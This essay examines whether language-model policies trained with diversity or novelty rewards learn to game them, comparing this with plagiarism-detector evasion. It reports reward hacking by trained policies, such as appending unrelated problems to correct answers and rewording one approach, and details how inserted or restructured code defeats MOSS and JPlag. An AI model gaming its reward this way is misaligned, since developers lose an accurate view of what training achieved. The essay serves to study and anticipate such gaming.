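# Can a policy earn novelty rewards by rewording the same answer? Lessons from plagiarism detection

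## What a novelty reward pays for, and when two answers are the same

A diversity reward is extra reward that a language model earns in training when its outputs differ from one another. Developers add it because training on correctness alone tends to leave a model with fewer ways of answering. Calculating this reward requires a detector, a procedure that scores how similar two outputs are. Detectors were already used to catch plagiarism. If a student copies a classmate's program and renames the variables, a detector that compares the two files as text may score them as dissimilar, even though the student has done no new programming.

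Suppose a prompt asks for the smallest value of x² − 6x + 14, and a model produces four answers. All four complete the square to get (x − 3)² + 5 and conclude that the minimum is 5. One uses numbered steps, another uses prose, a third replaces x with t, and the last is just a column of equations. A detector that compares wording scores them as different, so the model earns a diversity reward even though all four answers use the same solution.

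A model can earn a novelty reward by rewording the same answer, because common detectors respond strongly to wording and a reworded correct answer is usually still correct. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs in which some models kept up their difference scores while using fewer solution methods. A better detector is only a partial solution, because a new method that often fails can earn less than a familiar one even when the detector makes no mistakes.

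### How training narrows a model's answers

The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy. In mathematics and programming, a verifier, usually a program, checks each rollout and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

Much of the work on diversity rewards builds on one training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of rollouts and compares their rewards with each other. Each rollout gets an advantage:

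advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one rollout in four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If all four rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, advises logging the share of these groups from the first step, because the share grows as the policy improves.

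This arrangement does not favour variety. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, compare it to a teacher who gives full marks for every right answer, regardless of the method used. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, note that training maximises the total probability of all correct outputs. A policy that always gives the same correct solution therefore scores 1, as does one that spreads its probability evenly over every correct solution.

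Sampling makes a policy narrower, which indifference alone would not do. A common solution turns up in more rollouts, so it contributes more to each update and becomes even more common. Lochab and colleagues show that the expected gap between two correct solutions (measured as the logarithm of their probability ratio) widens at each step in proportion to the difference between their current probabilities. Rare solutions eventually drop out of the samples. With eight rollouts per prompt, a solution of probability 0.02 has only a 15% chance of appearing in a group, and a correct solution that does not appear gets no reinforcement. In a toy version with three correct outputs, where they could watch the whole distribution, nearly all the probability ended up on the output that was most likely at the start, or on an arbitrary one when all three started equally likely.

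Larger models also lose variety in their answers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on everyday user prompts. Its average fell from 5.28 to 2.08 on NoveltyBench, which measures how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same prompt. *ReCo* (2026) reports that GRPO concentrates on correct responses that the starting model already considered highly probable. This concentration is a loss for anyone who samples many attempts at a hard problem and needs only one to succeed.

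### The reward formula and its measures of difference

Most diversity rewards are variations on one formula:

reward = quality + λ × difference

Quality is the verifier's score of 1 or 0, or a graded score where no verifier exists. Difference is the detector's score for the rollout, commonly its average distance from the others in its group. The weight λ sets how much each unit of difference adds to the reward. When rollouts are compared with past outputs instead of the current group, the reward is usually called a novelty reward, and the arithmetic is the same. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, use this sum but add the difference term only for correct answers, so the policy gets no reward for varied but incorrect ones. Li and colleagues multiply quality by difference instead of adding them.

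Whether a reworded answer counts as new then depends on how the detector computes difference. The detectors that need the least compute count shared runs of words, called n-grams. "The sum of the roots is five" and "the roots add up to five" contain ten distinct two-word runs between them and share only "the roots", so a distance defined as the unshared fraction is 0.9, even though both state the same fact. Self-BLEU is a related measure that scores each output's n-gram overlap with all the others in a set, and one minus the average serves as the diversity score.

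Embedding distance compares whole texts. An encoder model turns each output into a vector, and the distance is usually one minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors. For mathematics, some detectors extract the equations from each solution and count those that appear in no other solution. Rewording the prose doesn't affect this count, but if the detector matches equations as strings, it treats the equivalent equations y = mx + b and mx − y + b = 0 as different.

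The remaining option is to have a model judge whether two answers are the same. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. In their example of four jokes about programming, two play on the double meaning of "bug". Each joke's score is the fraction of the other three that differ from it, so those two score 2/3 and the other two score 1. Lee and colleagues gave a large language model all the correct solutions to a problem and had it group them by method.

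### Surface variation and approach

Surface variation is a difference in wording, notation, layout or naming that leaves the substance unchanged. An answer's approach is its underlying strategy for solving the task. For mathematics, Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, their structural set-up of the problem, or their representational viewpoint.

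Solutions for the minimum of x² − 6x + 14 can differ in all of these ways. One solution uses calculus instead of algebra, setting the derivative 2x − 6 to zero to get x = 3 and a value of 5. Another sets the problem up differently, asking for which k the equation x² − 6x + 14 = k has a real solution; the discriminant gives k ≥ 5. A third uses the graph, which has height 14 at both x = 0 and x = 6, so by symmetry its lowest point is halfway between them, at x = 3. The four answers at the start of this section differ in none of these ways. They are reworded repetition, meaning several outputs that use one approach but score as different.

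Even a good detector of approaches has a somewhat unclear target, because people don't always agree on whether two solutions take the same approach. Someone could fairly object that the symmetry argument is completing the square with a picture added. When Lee and colleagues asked people with engineering-related degrees to label 80 pairs of solutions as the same approach or different, the two labels on each pair agreed 80% of the time. Agreement reached 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

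N-gram and embedding distance measure something other than a difference in approach, however blurred that difference may be. Among the solutions that Lee and colleagues collected, one pair used the same discriminant argument with different local algebra, and another used different mathematical mechanisms in similar notation. Both distances were larger for the pair that shared an approach. This is partly because most correct solutions restate the conditions and include routine set-up, whatever their approach. By their measure of word overlap, this shared material made up about 61% of the text for the median problem, so only a minority of the words conveyed the approach itself.

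The number of approaches also affects accuracy. Lee and colleagues took sets of 16 solutions by GPT-4o-mini and chose the most frequent answer in each set. Accuracy was 65.2% when all 16 solutions followed one approach and 71.6% when they covered four.

They track approaches through training with approach coverage, written cov@N, which is the expected number of distinct approaches among N correct sampled answers. Suppose 90% of a policy's correct answers complete the square and 10% use the derivative. Two correct samples will differ in approach with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so cov@2 is 1.18. If the policy split its correct answers evenly between the two approaches, cov@2 would be 1.5. Coverage therefore depends on both how many approaches a policy has and how evenly it uses them.

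In practice one estimates it from a finite pile of correct answers. If M answers fall into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, then

cov@N = the sum over groups of 1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the chance that a random draw of N answers includes that group. With four answers in groups of three and one, any draw of two must include the larger group and has an even chance of including the smaller, so cov@2 is 1.5. The grouping is itself a verdict by some judge, human or machine, and coverage is only as good as that verdict.

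All of this assumes that the task is a problem to be solved by some method. Rewording can turn one poem into another, but it doesn't change a proof. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts by the kind of difference a user would find meaningful. For a mathematics problem, that is a different solution strategy. For creative writing, it is a difference in elements such as plot, tone, genre or structure, so swapping in a few synonyms would not count there either. A question with one correct answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is largest, calls for no variety.

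They also asked people whether pairs of responses differed meaningfully. A simple measure of vocabulary difference correlated with those judgements at 0.70 in creative writing and 0.25 on questions with a single correct answer. They left out mathematical problem-solving because their annotators lacked the background. Even if a word-based detector is tolerable for stories, it may be close to useless for proofs.

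### What the formula pays for

An example with invented numbers shows what the formula encourages. Suppose λ is 0.5, wrong answers earn 0, and the policy knows one method that always works on the problem. It can repeat that method in nearly the same words, reword it, or try a new method that succeeds 40% of the time.

| Answer | Chance of being correct | Distance from other answers | Average reward |
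|---|---|---|---|
| Known method, repeated | 100% | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Known method, reworded | 100% | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| New method | 40% | 0.7 | 0.54 |

The new method earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.35 when it works and nothing when it fails, for an average of 0.54. Rewording earns more than twice that, even though the detector gives the new method a higher difference score.

Raising λ increases rewording's advantage here. The new method earns its bonus only 40% of the time, so each unit of λ adds 0.28 to its average reward and 0.6 to the reward for rewording. No value of λ can make the new method earn more on average than rewording unless its success rate times its distance exceeds rewording's distance.

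A perfect detector would give rewording a distance of 0 and a new method a distance of 1. Rewording would then earn a reward of 1 and the new method would average 0.4 × (1 + λ), so the new method would earn more only when λ is above 1.5. Published weights are far smaller. Hu and colleagues set λ at 0.1 and capped the difference score at 0.65, so the bonus never exceeds 0.065. With that bonus and a perfect detector, a new method would have to succeed about 94% of the time to match a known method that never fails. *DSDR* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) settled on a weight of 0.001 because larger values made training noisier without consistent gains.

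A λ above 1.5 steers the policy away from a method that always works and towards one that fails more often than not, at least until the new method is common enough to lose its bonus. The argument for accepting this is that success rates can improve with training. A method that works 40% of the time today may work 90% of the time later, but the policy can't get better at it if it vanishes from the samples first.

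Rewording is most attractive on problems the policy can already solve. If the known method succeeds only 20% of the time, rewording it earns 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26 under the original detector, less than half the new method's 0.54.

### Gaming without intent

Here, a policy "games" its reward when training raises the score without producing what the score was supposed to stand for. The policy doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, as a student does when renaming variables to fool a teacher. Sampling is random, so some rollouts will happen to use unusual phrasing. If the detector gives those rollouts a higher score, training makes that phrasing more probable, and the next batch contains more of it.

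The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward compresses what developers want into a score, and that optimisation then amplifies whichever features raise the score most easily. Hu and colleagues warn that a reward for diversity is considerably easier to obtain than one for correctness. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports a blatant case in which a policy learned to answer a school mathematics problem correctly and then append irrelevant text, which raised its diversity score.

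A small λ offers less protection than it seems to, because of how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose a group has four correct rollouts, three with the same low difference score and a fourth with a higher one. Their quality is equal, so the learning signal comes entirely from the bonus. Wan and colleagues count this as a benefit, because the group would otherwise provide no signal. But dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to the denominator. The fourth rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. If it is just a rewording, training reinforces the rewording as strongly as it would reinforce solving the problem. Li and colleagues drop the division because it amplifies noise in finely graded rewards, and λ then keeps its effect.

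A policy's difference score can therefore rise whether its range of methods narrows, stays the same or broadens. Suppose 70% of its correct answers complete the square and 30% use the derivative, for a cov@2 of 1.42, and training then raises the average distance between answers. If the split has moved to 95 and 5, cov@2 has fallen to about 1.10, and the policy has become narrower even though its answers look more varied. If the split is still 70 and 30, the reward has only changed the phrasing. If the split has reached 50 and 50, cov@2 has risen to 1.5 and the policy has broadened, though part of the higher difference score may still come from wording.

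A fall in coverage also doesn't prove that the diversity reward caused it, since GRPO narrows policies even without such a reward. If the same training without the reward would have ended at 99 and 1, then a policy at 95 and 5 has lost coverage, but the reward still preserved some. Judging the reward therefore requires comparing the trained policy with both the policy before training and a policy trained on quality alone.

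## Listing the likely evasions from plagiarism cases

A diversity reward encourages rewordings that lower a detector's similarity score while leaving the answer correct. Programming teachers have dealt with the same problem for decades, and researchers have counted the ways people disguise copied programs and measured how well they work. Before training starts, a developer can use these results to list behaviours to look for.

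### How token-based detectors work

MOSS and JPlag, the detectors that programming courses use most, compare the structure of programs instead of their text. JPlag parses each program and converts it into a sequence of tokens, one for each structural element, such as the start of a loop, a variable declaration or a method call. It drops comments, layout, names and literal values. A loop that counts the characters in its input becomes "apply, begin while, assign, end while", whatever the counter is called.

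JPlag then searches for runs of tokens that two programs share, using a procedure set out by Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (2002). It finds the longest run common to both sequences, marks it so that no later match can reuse its tokens, and repeats this until no unmarked run reaches a minimum length. The score is the share of tokens that the matches cover:

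similarity = 2 × matched tokens / (tokens in program A + tokens in program B)

The minimum length prevents matches on short runs that occur by chance in unrelated programs. JPlag's default was nine tokens in 2002. Prechelt and colleagues tried values from 3 to 40 and concluded that any fixed value is a compromise, since a low one produces chance matches and a high one misses copied passages.

MOSS also has a minimum match length, but it uses a different method, which *Mossad* (Devore-McDonald and Berger, 2020) explains. MOSS replaces every name in a program with the same placeholder, cuts the token sequence into overlapping runs of k tokens, and converts each run into a number called a hash. To save work, it keeps only the smallest hash in each window of neighbouring hashes. Those hashes are the program's fingerprint, and MOSS reports the passages where two fingerprints match. Programs that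 share no run of k tokens have no hashes in common, except by chance, so k acts as the minimum length.

A few harmless edits can therefore hide a copy completely. Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Same Same But Different*, give the example of a short Java method that prints one plus the square root of each whole number below n. The edited version uses a while loop instead of a for loop, which moves the counter's declaration above the loop and its increment to the end. It also folds a separate "add one" line into the print statement. Both versions print the same numbers. Side by side, their tokens look like this:

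| Original | Edited version | Shared run |
|---|---|---|
| method start, variable | method start, variable | 2 tokens |
| (nothing) | variable | none |
| loop start, variable | loop start, variable | 2 tokens |
| assign, variable | apply | none |
| apply, assign | apply, assign | 2 tokens |
| apply | assign | none |
| loop end, method end | loop end, method end | 2 tokens |

The four shared runs cover 8 of the 11 tokens in each version, or 73%. But each run is only two tokens long, so a minimum length of three discards all of them and similarity falls to 0%. The 0% depends on pairing the sequences row by row, as Maisch and colleagues do. JPlag can also match runs at different positions, and these sequences share one run of three (variable, loop start, variable), which would give 2 × 3 / 22 = 27%. With a minimum of four or more, both methods give 0%.

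In principle, longer programs also need few edits. Inserting one foreign token at each of 12 places can leave a 100-token program with no intact run of nine, while making it only 12% longer. Real edits add more tokens, because an inserted statement usually contains several and can only go in certain places. Adding foreign tokens at the end lowers the similarity score much less. An intact 100-token copy followed by 100 foreign tokens still scores 2 × 100 / (100 + 200) = 67%.

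Very short outputs can also escape comparison. *Clustering MOOC Programming Solutions to Diversify Their Presentation to Students* (2024) used JPlag to group students' answers and found that it skips Python solutions with fewer than 12 tokens. On that study's platform, JPlag could process every solution for only 5.3% of the tasks. A diversity reward built on such a detector would need a rule for answers too short to compare, and counting them as "not similar" would reward brevity.

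### Five classes of disguise

The five usual classes of disguise, ordered from least to most change in a program's structure, are renaming, reordering, inserting material that has no effect, restructuring, and rewriting by a language model. Researchers have counted people's use of the first four. Prechelt and colleagues posted 12 student programs online and asked volunteers to disguise copies of them without spending too much time. Most took between 7 and 40 minutes. The researchers then checked which changes had made JPlag lose the match where they occurred.

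Renaming was popular, but all 44 attempts failed because JPlag had already dropped the names. Volunteers reordered declarations 55 times and succeeded only 9 times, because the pieces they moved were usually longer than the minimum length and JPlag found them in their new places. Devore-McDonald and Berger found that MOSS also still matched whole functions after they rearranged them, but missed rearrangements of only one or two lines.

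Inserting or restructuring code worked far more often. Adding or removing redundant material worked 14 times out of 15. Changing control structures, such as replacing a for loop with a while loop, worked all 35 times. Moving part of an expression into a temporary variable, or back again, worked all 28 times.

Even so, fewer than 10% of the disguised programs escaped detection. A change hides only the few lines around it, so a copy escapes only if its author makes changes throughout the program, and few volunteers had the patience to do that. Program length probably mattered too. With a cutoff at 50% similarity, JPlag flagged 92% of the copied pairs for a game that averaged 263 lines and 73% for an exercise that averaged 43.

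In later tests, too, how much of a program was changed mattered more than how clever the changes were. In *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools*, Cheers, Lin and Smith (2021) generated copies with the kinds of changes that undergraduates make, varied how much of each program they altered, and ran 11 detectors on the results. Small structural changes spread throughout a program defeated the detectors, although JPlag and a similar tool, Plaggie, were the most robust.

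*Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026) describes how someone can ask a language model to paraphrase a program and get back one that differs in vocabulary, syntax and structure but behaves the same. According to the paper, this greatly reduces the effort of disguising a copy. A single rewrite of this kind can combine the other four classes of evasion.

Plagiarism in prose closely parallels plagiarism in code. *Methods for Detecting Paraphrase Plagiarism* (Thompson and Bowerman, 2017) lists the most common techniques as substituting, inserting or deleting words, and reordering words and phrases. *Plagiarism Meets Paraphrasing* (Barrón-Cedeño, Vila and colleagues, 2013) sorted the paraphrases in a collection of plagiarised passages into 20 types and compared them with the results of a detection competition. Word substitution was the most common type.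 Passages were harder to detect when they contained many changes or more complex ones, which fits the findings on code.

In one of their examples, "First we came to the tall palm trees" becomes "We got to some rather biggish palm trees first". This replaces some words and moves "first" to the end, much as a student might rename variables and reorder lines. The changes are harder to undo in prose. JPlag can discard names because they don't affect what a program does, but words carry a sentence's meaning, so a detector that discarded them would have little left to compare. Rewording is therefore a serious disguise for prose, even though renaming is the weakest one for code, and most language-model outputs are at least partly prose. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues also found that paraphrasing tends to shorten a text, so a developer who watches only for longer answers could miss it.

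### How far each disguise lowers the score

Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, measured the stronger classes on six university programming assignments. One set of copies contained automatically inserted statements with no effect. A second was automatically refactored, which changes a program's structure but preserves its behaviour. For a third, GPT-4 rewrote the programs under 15 different prompts. The table gives the median JPlag similarity between copies and their sources, without the defences they also tested, next to the median for programs that students wrote independently.

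| Assignment | Unrelated programs | Insertion | Refactoring | GPT-4 rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (Java) | 6.1% | 5.3% | 13.9% | 28.2% |
| Graph search (Java) | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.8% | 54.6% |
| Minimum spanning tree (Java) | 0.0% | 19.6% | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| Board game (Java) | 16.2% | 18.7% | 35.0% | not tested |
| Homework 1 (C++) | 9.9% | 19.5% | not tested | 19.7% |
| Homework 5 (C++) | 12.0% | 19.2% | not tested | 41.3% |

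After insertion, the median similarity of copies to their sources was between 5.29% and 19.59%. For most assignments, that was within ten percentage points of the median for unrelated programs. In tic-tac-toe, copies were slightly less similar to their sources than honest students' programs were to each other. The clearest exception was the minimum spanning tree assignment, where unrelated programs had a median of zero and copies still stood out.

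Insertion also lowered the score more than rewriting on every assignment where they tested both, though only barely on the first C++ homework. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to how far it lowers the score. Inserted statements break up the runs that JPlag matches, while even an extensive rewrite can leave some long runs intact. GPT-4's results also varied widely, partly because some prompts called for only minor changes.

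Models newer than GPT-4 do much more. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, had coding agents rewrite whole open-source projects of roughly 900 to 10,000 lines, with access to the original code. Of 54 rewrites where the agents were asked for a new architecture, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag, and 34 of those 42 also passed tests comparing their behaviour with the original's. Nobody asked the agents to hide anything. Some of the new architectures may be real changes of approach, so a low score doesn't prove disguise, but the results show how easily a capable model can leave a token detector with little to match.

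In the same experiment, Moumoula and colleagues gave the same agent the same project and prompt three times. Differences between these repeated runs accounted for 61% of the variance in scores, while the choice of project accounted for 14% and the choice of agent for under 1%. In 7 of 18 combinations, the three runs fell on both sides of the 25% line. This matters for training because reinforcement learning works on this kind of variation between samples.

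### Mossad

Twenty-two years before those agents, *Cheating Cheating Detectors* (Collberg, Myles and Stepp, 2004) described a student who transforms a copy, submits it to the detector MOSS with the original, and repeats this until no similarity remains. The paper also reports a test of eight changes to a small Java program, each made separately and compared with the original in MOSS. Only a simple renaming produced a match, at 98%. Compiling the program and decompiling it again reduced the match to zero. Most of the other changes also involved decompiling, so the test can't separate their effects from that of decompiling.

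Mossad, the system that Devore-McDonald and Berger built, automates such a loop. MOSS hashes runs of k tokens, so a single extra token inside a run changes its hash and destroys the match. Mossad therefore draws a random line from a pool that starts with the program's own lines and can also include about 30 common statements, and inserts it at a random place. It then compiles the result with optimisation and compares it with the compiled original. An optimising compiler deletes code that has no effect, so the two compiled files are identical if the insertion was harmless. If they differ, Mossad discards the insertion and tries again.

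When an insertion passes, Mossad runs MOSS to measure how similar the new version is to the original, and stops if the score has reached a target. Otherwise it keeps the insertion, adds another copy of the line to the pool, making it more likely to be picked again, and continues. The usual target was 25%, below the average of 30% at which surveyed teachers said they become suspicious.

Pairs that included a Mossad copy averaged 15.4% similarity, against 26.2% for pairs of honest programs. MOSS reports only the 250 most similar pairs, so the honest average is higher than it would be across the whole class. Still, no Mossad copy in this test scored above 24%. Nearly all Mossad runs finished within eight minutes, and the copies also did well against JPlag and two other detectors. When 30 doctoral students in a teacher-training course graded a mix of honest and disguised programs, they rated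 both about equally for readability and reported nothing suspicious.

Training works in roughly the same way. Random changes supply variation, a correctness check removes the ones that alter the result, and whatever survives becomes more probable. But Mossad uses MOSS only to decide when to stop, and it keeps every insertion that passes the compiler check, whether or not the insertion lowered the score. In reinforcement learning, the size of each score affects the update, so wording that raises the difference score more is reinforced more. Since a search that barely uses the score can defeat MOSS in minutes, a search guided by the score should have little trouble.

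A second experiment is even closer to a diversity reward. Devore-McDonald and Berger made 30 copies of each of five programs and compared the copies with each other. Each set of 30 contains 435 pairs, and even the 250 most similar pairs averaged only 12.1% similarity, with a maximum of 27%. Mossad's goal was only to make each copy differ from its source, but the copies also differed from each other because each had received its own random insertions.

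A simpler version that always inserted the same lines in the same places could hide one copy, but it failed this test completely because all its copies of a program were identical. Another version chose its lines at random but was more limited in where it could put them, and it did not use MOSS. Its copies averaged 24.2% similarity, with some pairs as high as 46%.

The inserted code makes the copies longer. When Sağlam and Schmid ran Mossad against JPlag without defences, the typical program grew by 87% on one assignment and 101% on the other. Perfectly placed single tokens would have needed only 12%, but Mossad adds more because it inserts whole statements at random positions.

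### Predictions for trained policies

Turning these classes into predictions requires changing the assumption about what limits disguise. A student is limited mainly by effort, while a policy is limited by the chance that a change will make a correct answer wrong, plus any penalty for length. Each prediction in the table compares a policy trained with a diversity reward to one trained the same way without it.

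| Evasion | Expected behaviour | Detectors it would defeat | Sign it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Varies letters, labels and synonyms in otherwise identical answers | N-gram overlap and exact matching of equations, but not token matching | Replacing names with placeholders removes most of the difference |
| Reordering | States facts or independent steps in a different order | Token matching, if the moved pieces are shorter than the minimum length; n-gram overlap only slightly | The steps of two answers pair off one to one |
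| Insertion | Adds checks, restatements, side remarks or unused code | Token matching, n-gram overlap and embedding distance; counts of unique equations, if it adds equations | Answers grow longer and stay complete after someone deletes the additions |
| Restructuring | Splits or merges steps, rearranges equations, swaps equivalent loops | Token matching and exact matching of equations | Two answers pass through the same intermediate results |
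| Rewriting | Recasts the whole answer in another format, tone or level of detail | N-gram overlap, token matching and, to some extent, embedding distance | Little in any one answer; across many, difference scores rise while approach coverage doesn't |

Where extra length isn't penalised, insertion should be the easiest evasion that still passes the correctness check. A mathematics verifier typically checks only the final answer, and a code verifier runs tests, so added text passes both if it leaves the answer or the code's behaviour unchanged. The safest place to add text is after the solution, because the policy writes from left to right and later words can't affect earlier reasoning. The policy that learned to append irrelevant text to correct school mathematics answers fits this prediction, although one case doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

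Where a policy puts its additions should depend on the detector. Material at the end only dilutes a token-matching score, so a policy facing that kind of detector would gain more by spreading additions through the answer. An encoder that turns the whole text into one vector should be less sensitive to position, so additions at the end would probably be enough. They would also considerably raise a distance based on two-word n-grams. If two policies' answers share their first 100 words and then differ for another 100, about two thirds of the distinct two-word n-grams across both answers appear in only one of them.

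If length is penalized, or the training set-up cuts answers off, the policy is more likely to rewrite the prose around the calculations, which is almost as safe as insertion and needs no extra room. Restructuring the mathematics will probably come later, since every rearranged equation could introduce a mistake. A developer could refute these predictions by finding that difference scores rise along with coverage, or that stripping out names and additions doesn't reduce the measured difference.

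### Where the comparison with students fails

Plagiarism cases are useful for predicting how a policy might disguise a repeated answer, because in both settings the disguised version must still be correct. A copied program that doesn't run gets no marks, and under many diversity rewards an incorrect answer gets no bonus. This rules out random noise as a disguise and favours changes that don't alter the substance.

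But a plagiarism detector should give a low score to two students who independently write the same algorithm, because neither has copied, whereas a diversity reward should treat their programs as a repetition. In Sağlam and Schmid's minimum spanning tree assignment, students had to use Prim's algorithm, and the median similarity between unrelated solutions was still 0%. A reward of one minus JPlag similarity would give a group of such programs nearly the maximum, though they all use the same approach and none is disguised. A policy may therefore receive much of the reward before it has learned any evasion.

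A student also needs only one copy to get past the detector, whereas the diversity reward is highest when all the rollouts in a group differ from each other, which means 28 pairs in a group of eight. A single odd style would gain the policy nothing once every rollout used it, just as the version of Mossad with fixed insertions produced copies that matched each other. The policy is more likely to learn a range of formats and phrasings and sample from them at random. If a novelty reward compares outputs with past ones, that range should keep changing during training.

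Policies are also a harder case than students because they get more feedback. Students rarely see their similarity scores, and even Mossad stops once it reaches its target. A policy receives a graded score for each rollout over thousands of updates, and a larger difference always increases the reward unless the developer caps the bonus. We should therefore expect stranger outputs from a policy than from students who only want to stay below a teacher's threshold. Students also have to worry that a person might read their work, but human judgment doesn't affect a policy's reward unless the developer includes it.

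Plagiarism detection long relied on evasion being hard. Sherlock's developer argued that students who can avoid detection "can program to a good standard already". Mossad, which defeated Sherlock among other detectors, undermined that assumption for small assignments. In the tests by Moumoula and colleagues, agents took a median of 18 minutes to produce the first version of a rewritten project, not counting repairs.

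The assumption never held for a policy, because it writes every answer from scratch and different wording takes no more computation than the same wording. But the policy will often get a new approach wrong at first.

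## What policies trained for diversity have been found to do

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem before anyone applied diversity rewards to language models. In 2019 Eysenbach and colleagues trained simulated agents to acquire varied skills without a task, in work that Hu and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own. An agent earned reward when a classifier could identify the skill it was using from the states it visited. A classifier can do this from tiny but consistent differences, so agents can satisfy the objective with movements that barely differ.

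Many diversity rewards use the average distance between outputs. In 2020 Parker-Holder and colleagues pointed out that a policy can earn a high average with a few tight clusters of outputs placed far apart. Suppose four answers form two pairs of duplicates, with a distance of 1 between the pairs. Of the six possible pairings, two have distance 0 and four have distance 1, so the average is 0.67. Four answers that all differ from each other by 0.67 get the same average, though none repeats another.

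In September 2025, *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* proposed a fix called Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). DQO rewards the volume that the embedding vectors of a group's answers span, using the determinant of a matrix of their pairwise similarities. A duplicate adds no volume. The two pairs of duplicates therefore have a determinant of 0, while the four different answers have one of about 0.59. (In practice DQO adds 1 to each diagonal entry, because it uses the determinant's logarithm and zero has none. The two values become 9 and 13.9.)

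In a small test in the same paper, the researchers asked each trained model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. The model trained on quality alone recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. With a reward for average distance, the answers clustered as predicted: New Orleans came up 48 times, Asheville 37 times, and two other cities made up the rest. With the determinant as the reward, the model recommended eleven cities, but three of them made up 86 of the 100 answers.

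Training with a better measure of spread can therefore improve the spread of a policy's answers. But the determinant depends only on where an encoder places the texts, and it can't be used to separate an answer's substance from everything else in the text.

### Unrelated problems after a correct answer

A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained with DQO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. At first, the quality part of the reward depended only on the final answer, and the model learned to append irrelevant text to its correct answers, as described earlier.

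One of the two printed examples is a problem about Gretchen, who has 70 gold coins and 30 more gold coins than silver ones. The policy correctly works out that she has 40 silver coins and 110 in total. It then writes an unrelated multiple-choice question about the units digit of a sum of powers of 5, with four options, and starts to solve it.

This works because correct solutions to Gretchen's problem all subtract 30 from 70 and add the result to 70, so they are bound to resemble each other. Appending a different problem to each rollout moves the vectors apart, and the answer still counts as correct as long as the checker ignores the text after it.

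The developers then multiplied the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that only text related to the question would earn the bonus. The policy kept adding text, but the additions now shared the prompt's vocabulary. The second example asks how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days. The policy correctly answers 5, then invents a problem about Bobby's dog, which needs a two-minute walk for every meal. The problem includes a rule about days when the dog eats twice, but the policy ignores it and multiplies 2 by 7 to get 14.

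The response marks both 5 and 14 as final answers in GSM8K's format. A checker that read only the last marked answer would have graded the response as wrong. Using such a checker might have discouraged the policy from adding complete extra problems, but not unfinished ones like the one that followed the problem about Gretchen's coins.

A reward model, which is a separate model that scores the quality of the whole response, did stop the padding. The developers used one for their main experiments and list the need for it as a limitation, since training for reasoning usually relies on checking final answers. They don't report how many rollouts contained padding or how early in training it appeared, so the examples show that a policy can learn to pad its responses, but not how often it does.

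A second case is DIVER, a method from Hu and colleagues that gives a diversity bonus only for correct answers. To test that restriction, they also trained versions that gave the bonus for all answers or only for wrong ones. In both, the policy earned more bonus by writing far longer responses, and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor, so rewarding varied wrong answers did damage even without the padding.

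Hu and colleagues' policies could earn the bonus without solving anything, so giving it only to correct answers was an effective defence. That rule would not have stopped DQO's policy, which did solve the problem.

### Rewording within one approach

Rewording is harder to detect than padding, which is easy to spot by reading the outputs. Each reworded answer looks like an ordinary solution, so detecting rewording requires a separate count of approaches. Lee and colleagues made such a count in June 2026. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics for 100 steps, using GRPO alone, DQO, or one of two versions of DIVER. DIVER-TD rewards textual difference, meaning that a solution shares few n-grams with the others in its group. DIVER-ED rewards equations that appear in no other solution.

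Approach coverage was measured on problems known to have at least three workable approaches, and GPT-5.2 grouped the correct solutions. Accuracy was measured on a separate set of olympiad problems. In the table, pass@32 is the percentage of the olympiad problems with at least one correct attempt out of 32.

| Training | 3B pass@32 | 3B cov@16 | 7B pass@32 | 7B cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.30 | 2.302 | 66.52 | 1.956 |
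| GRPO | 64.44 | 1.786 | 71.70 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 63.85 | 1.853 | 66.20 | 1.508 |
| DIVER-TD | 65.93 | 1.519 | 72.19 | 1.524 |
| DIVER-ED | 66.67 | 1.884 | 71.11 | 1.573 |

Every trained policy covers fewer approaches than its starting model, including those that earned a bonus for giving different answers. DIVER's textual and equation diversity scores held up over the same period. A developer who watched only those scores would have concluded the policy had kept its variety.

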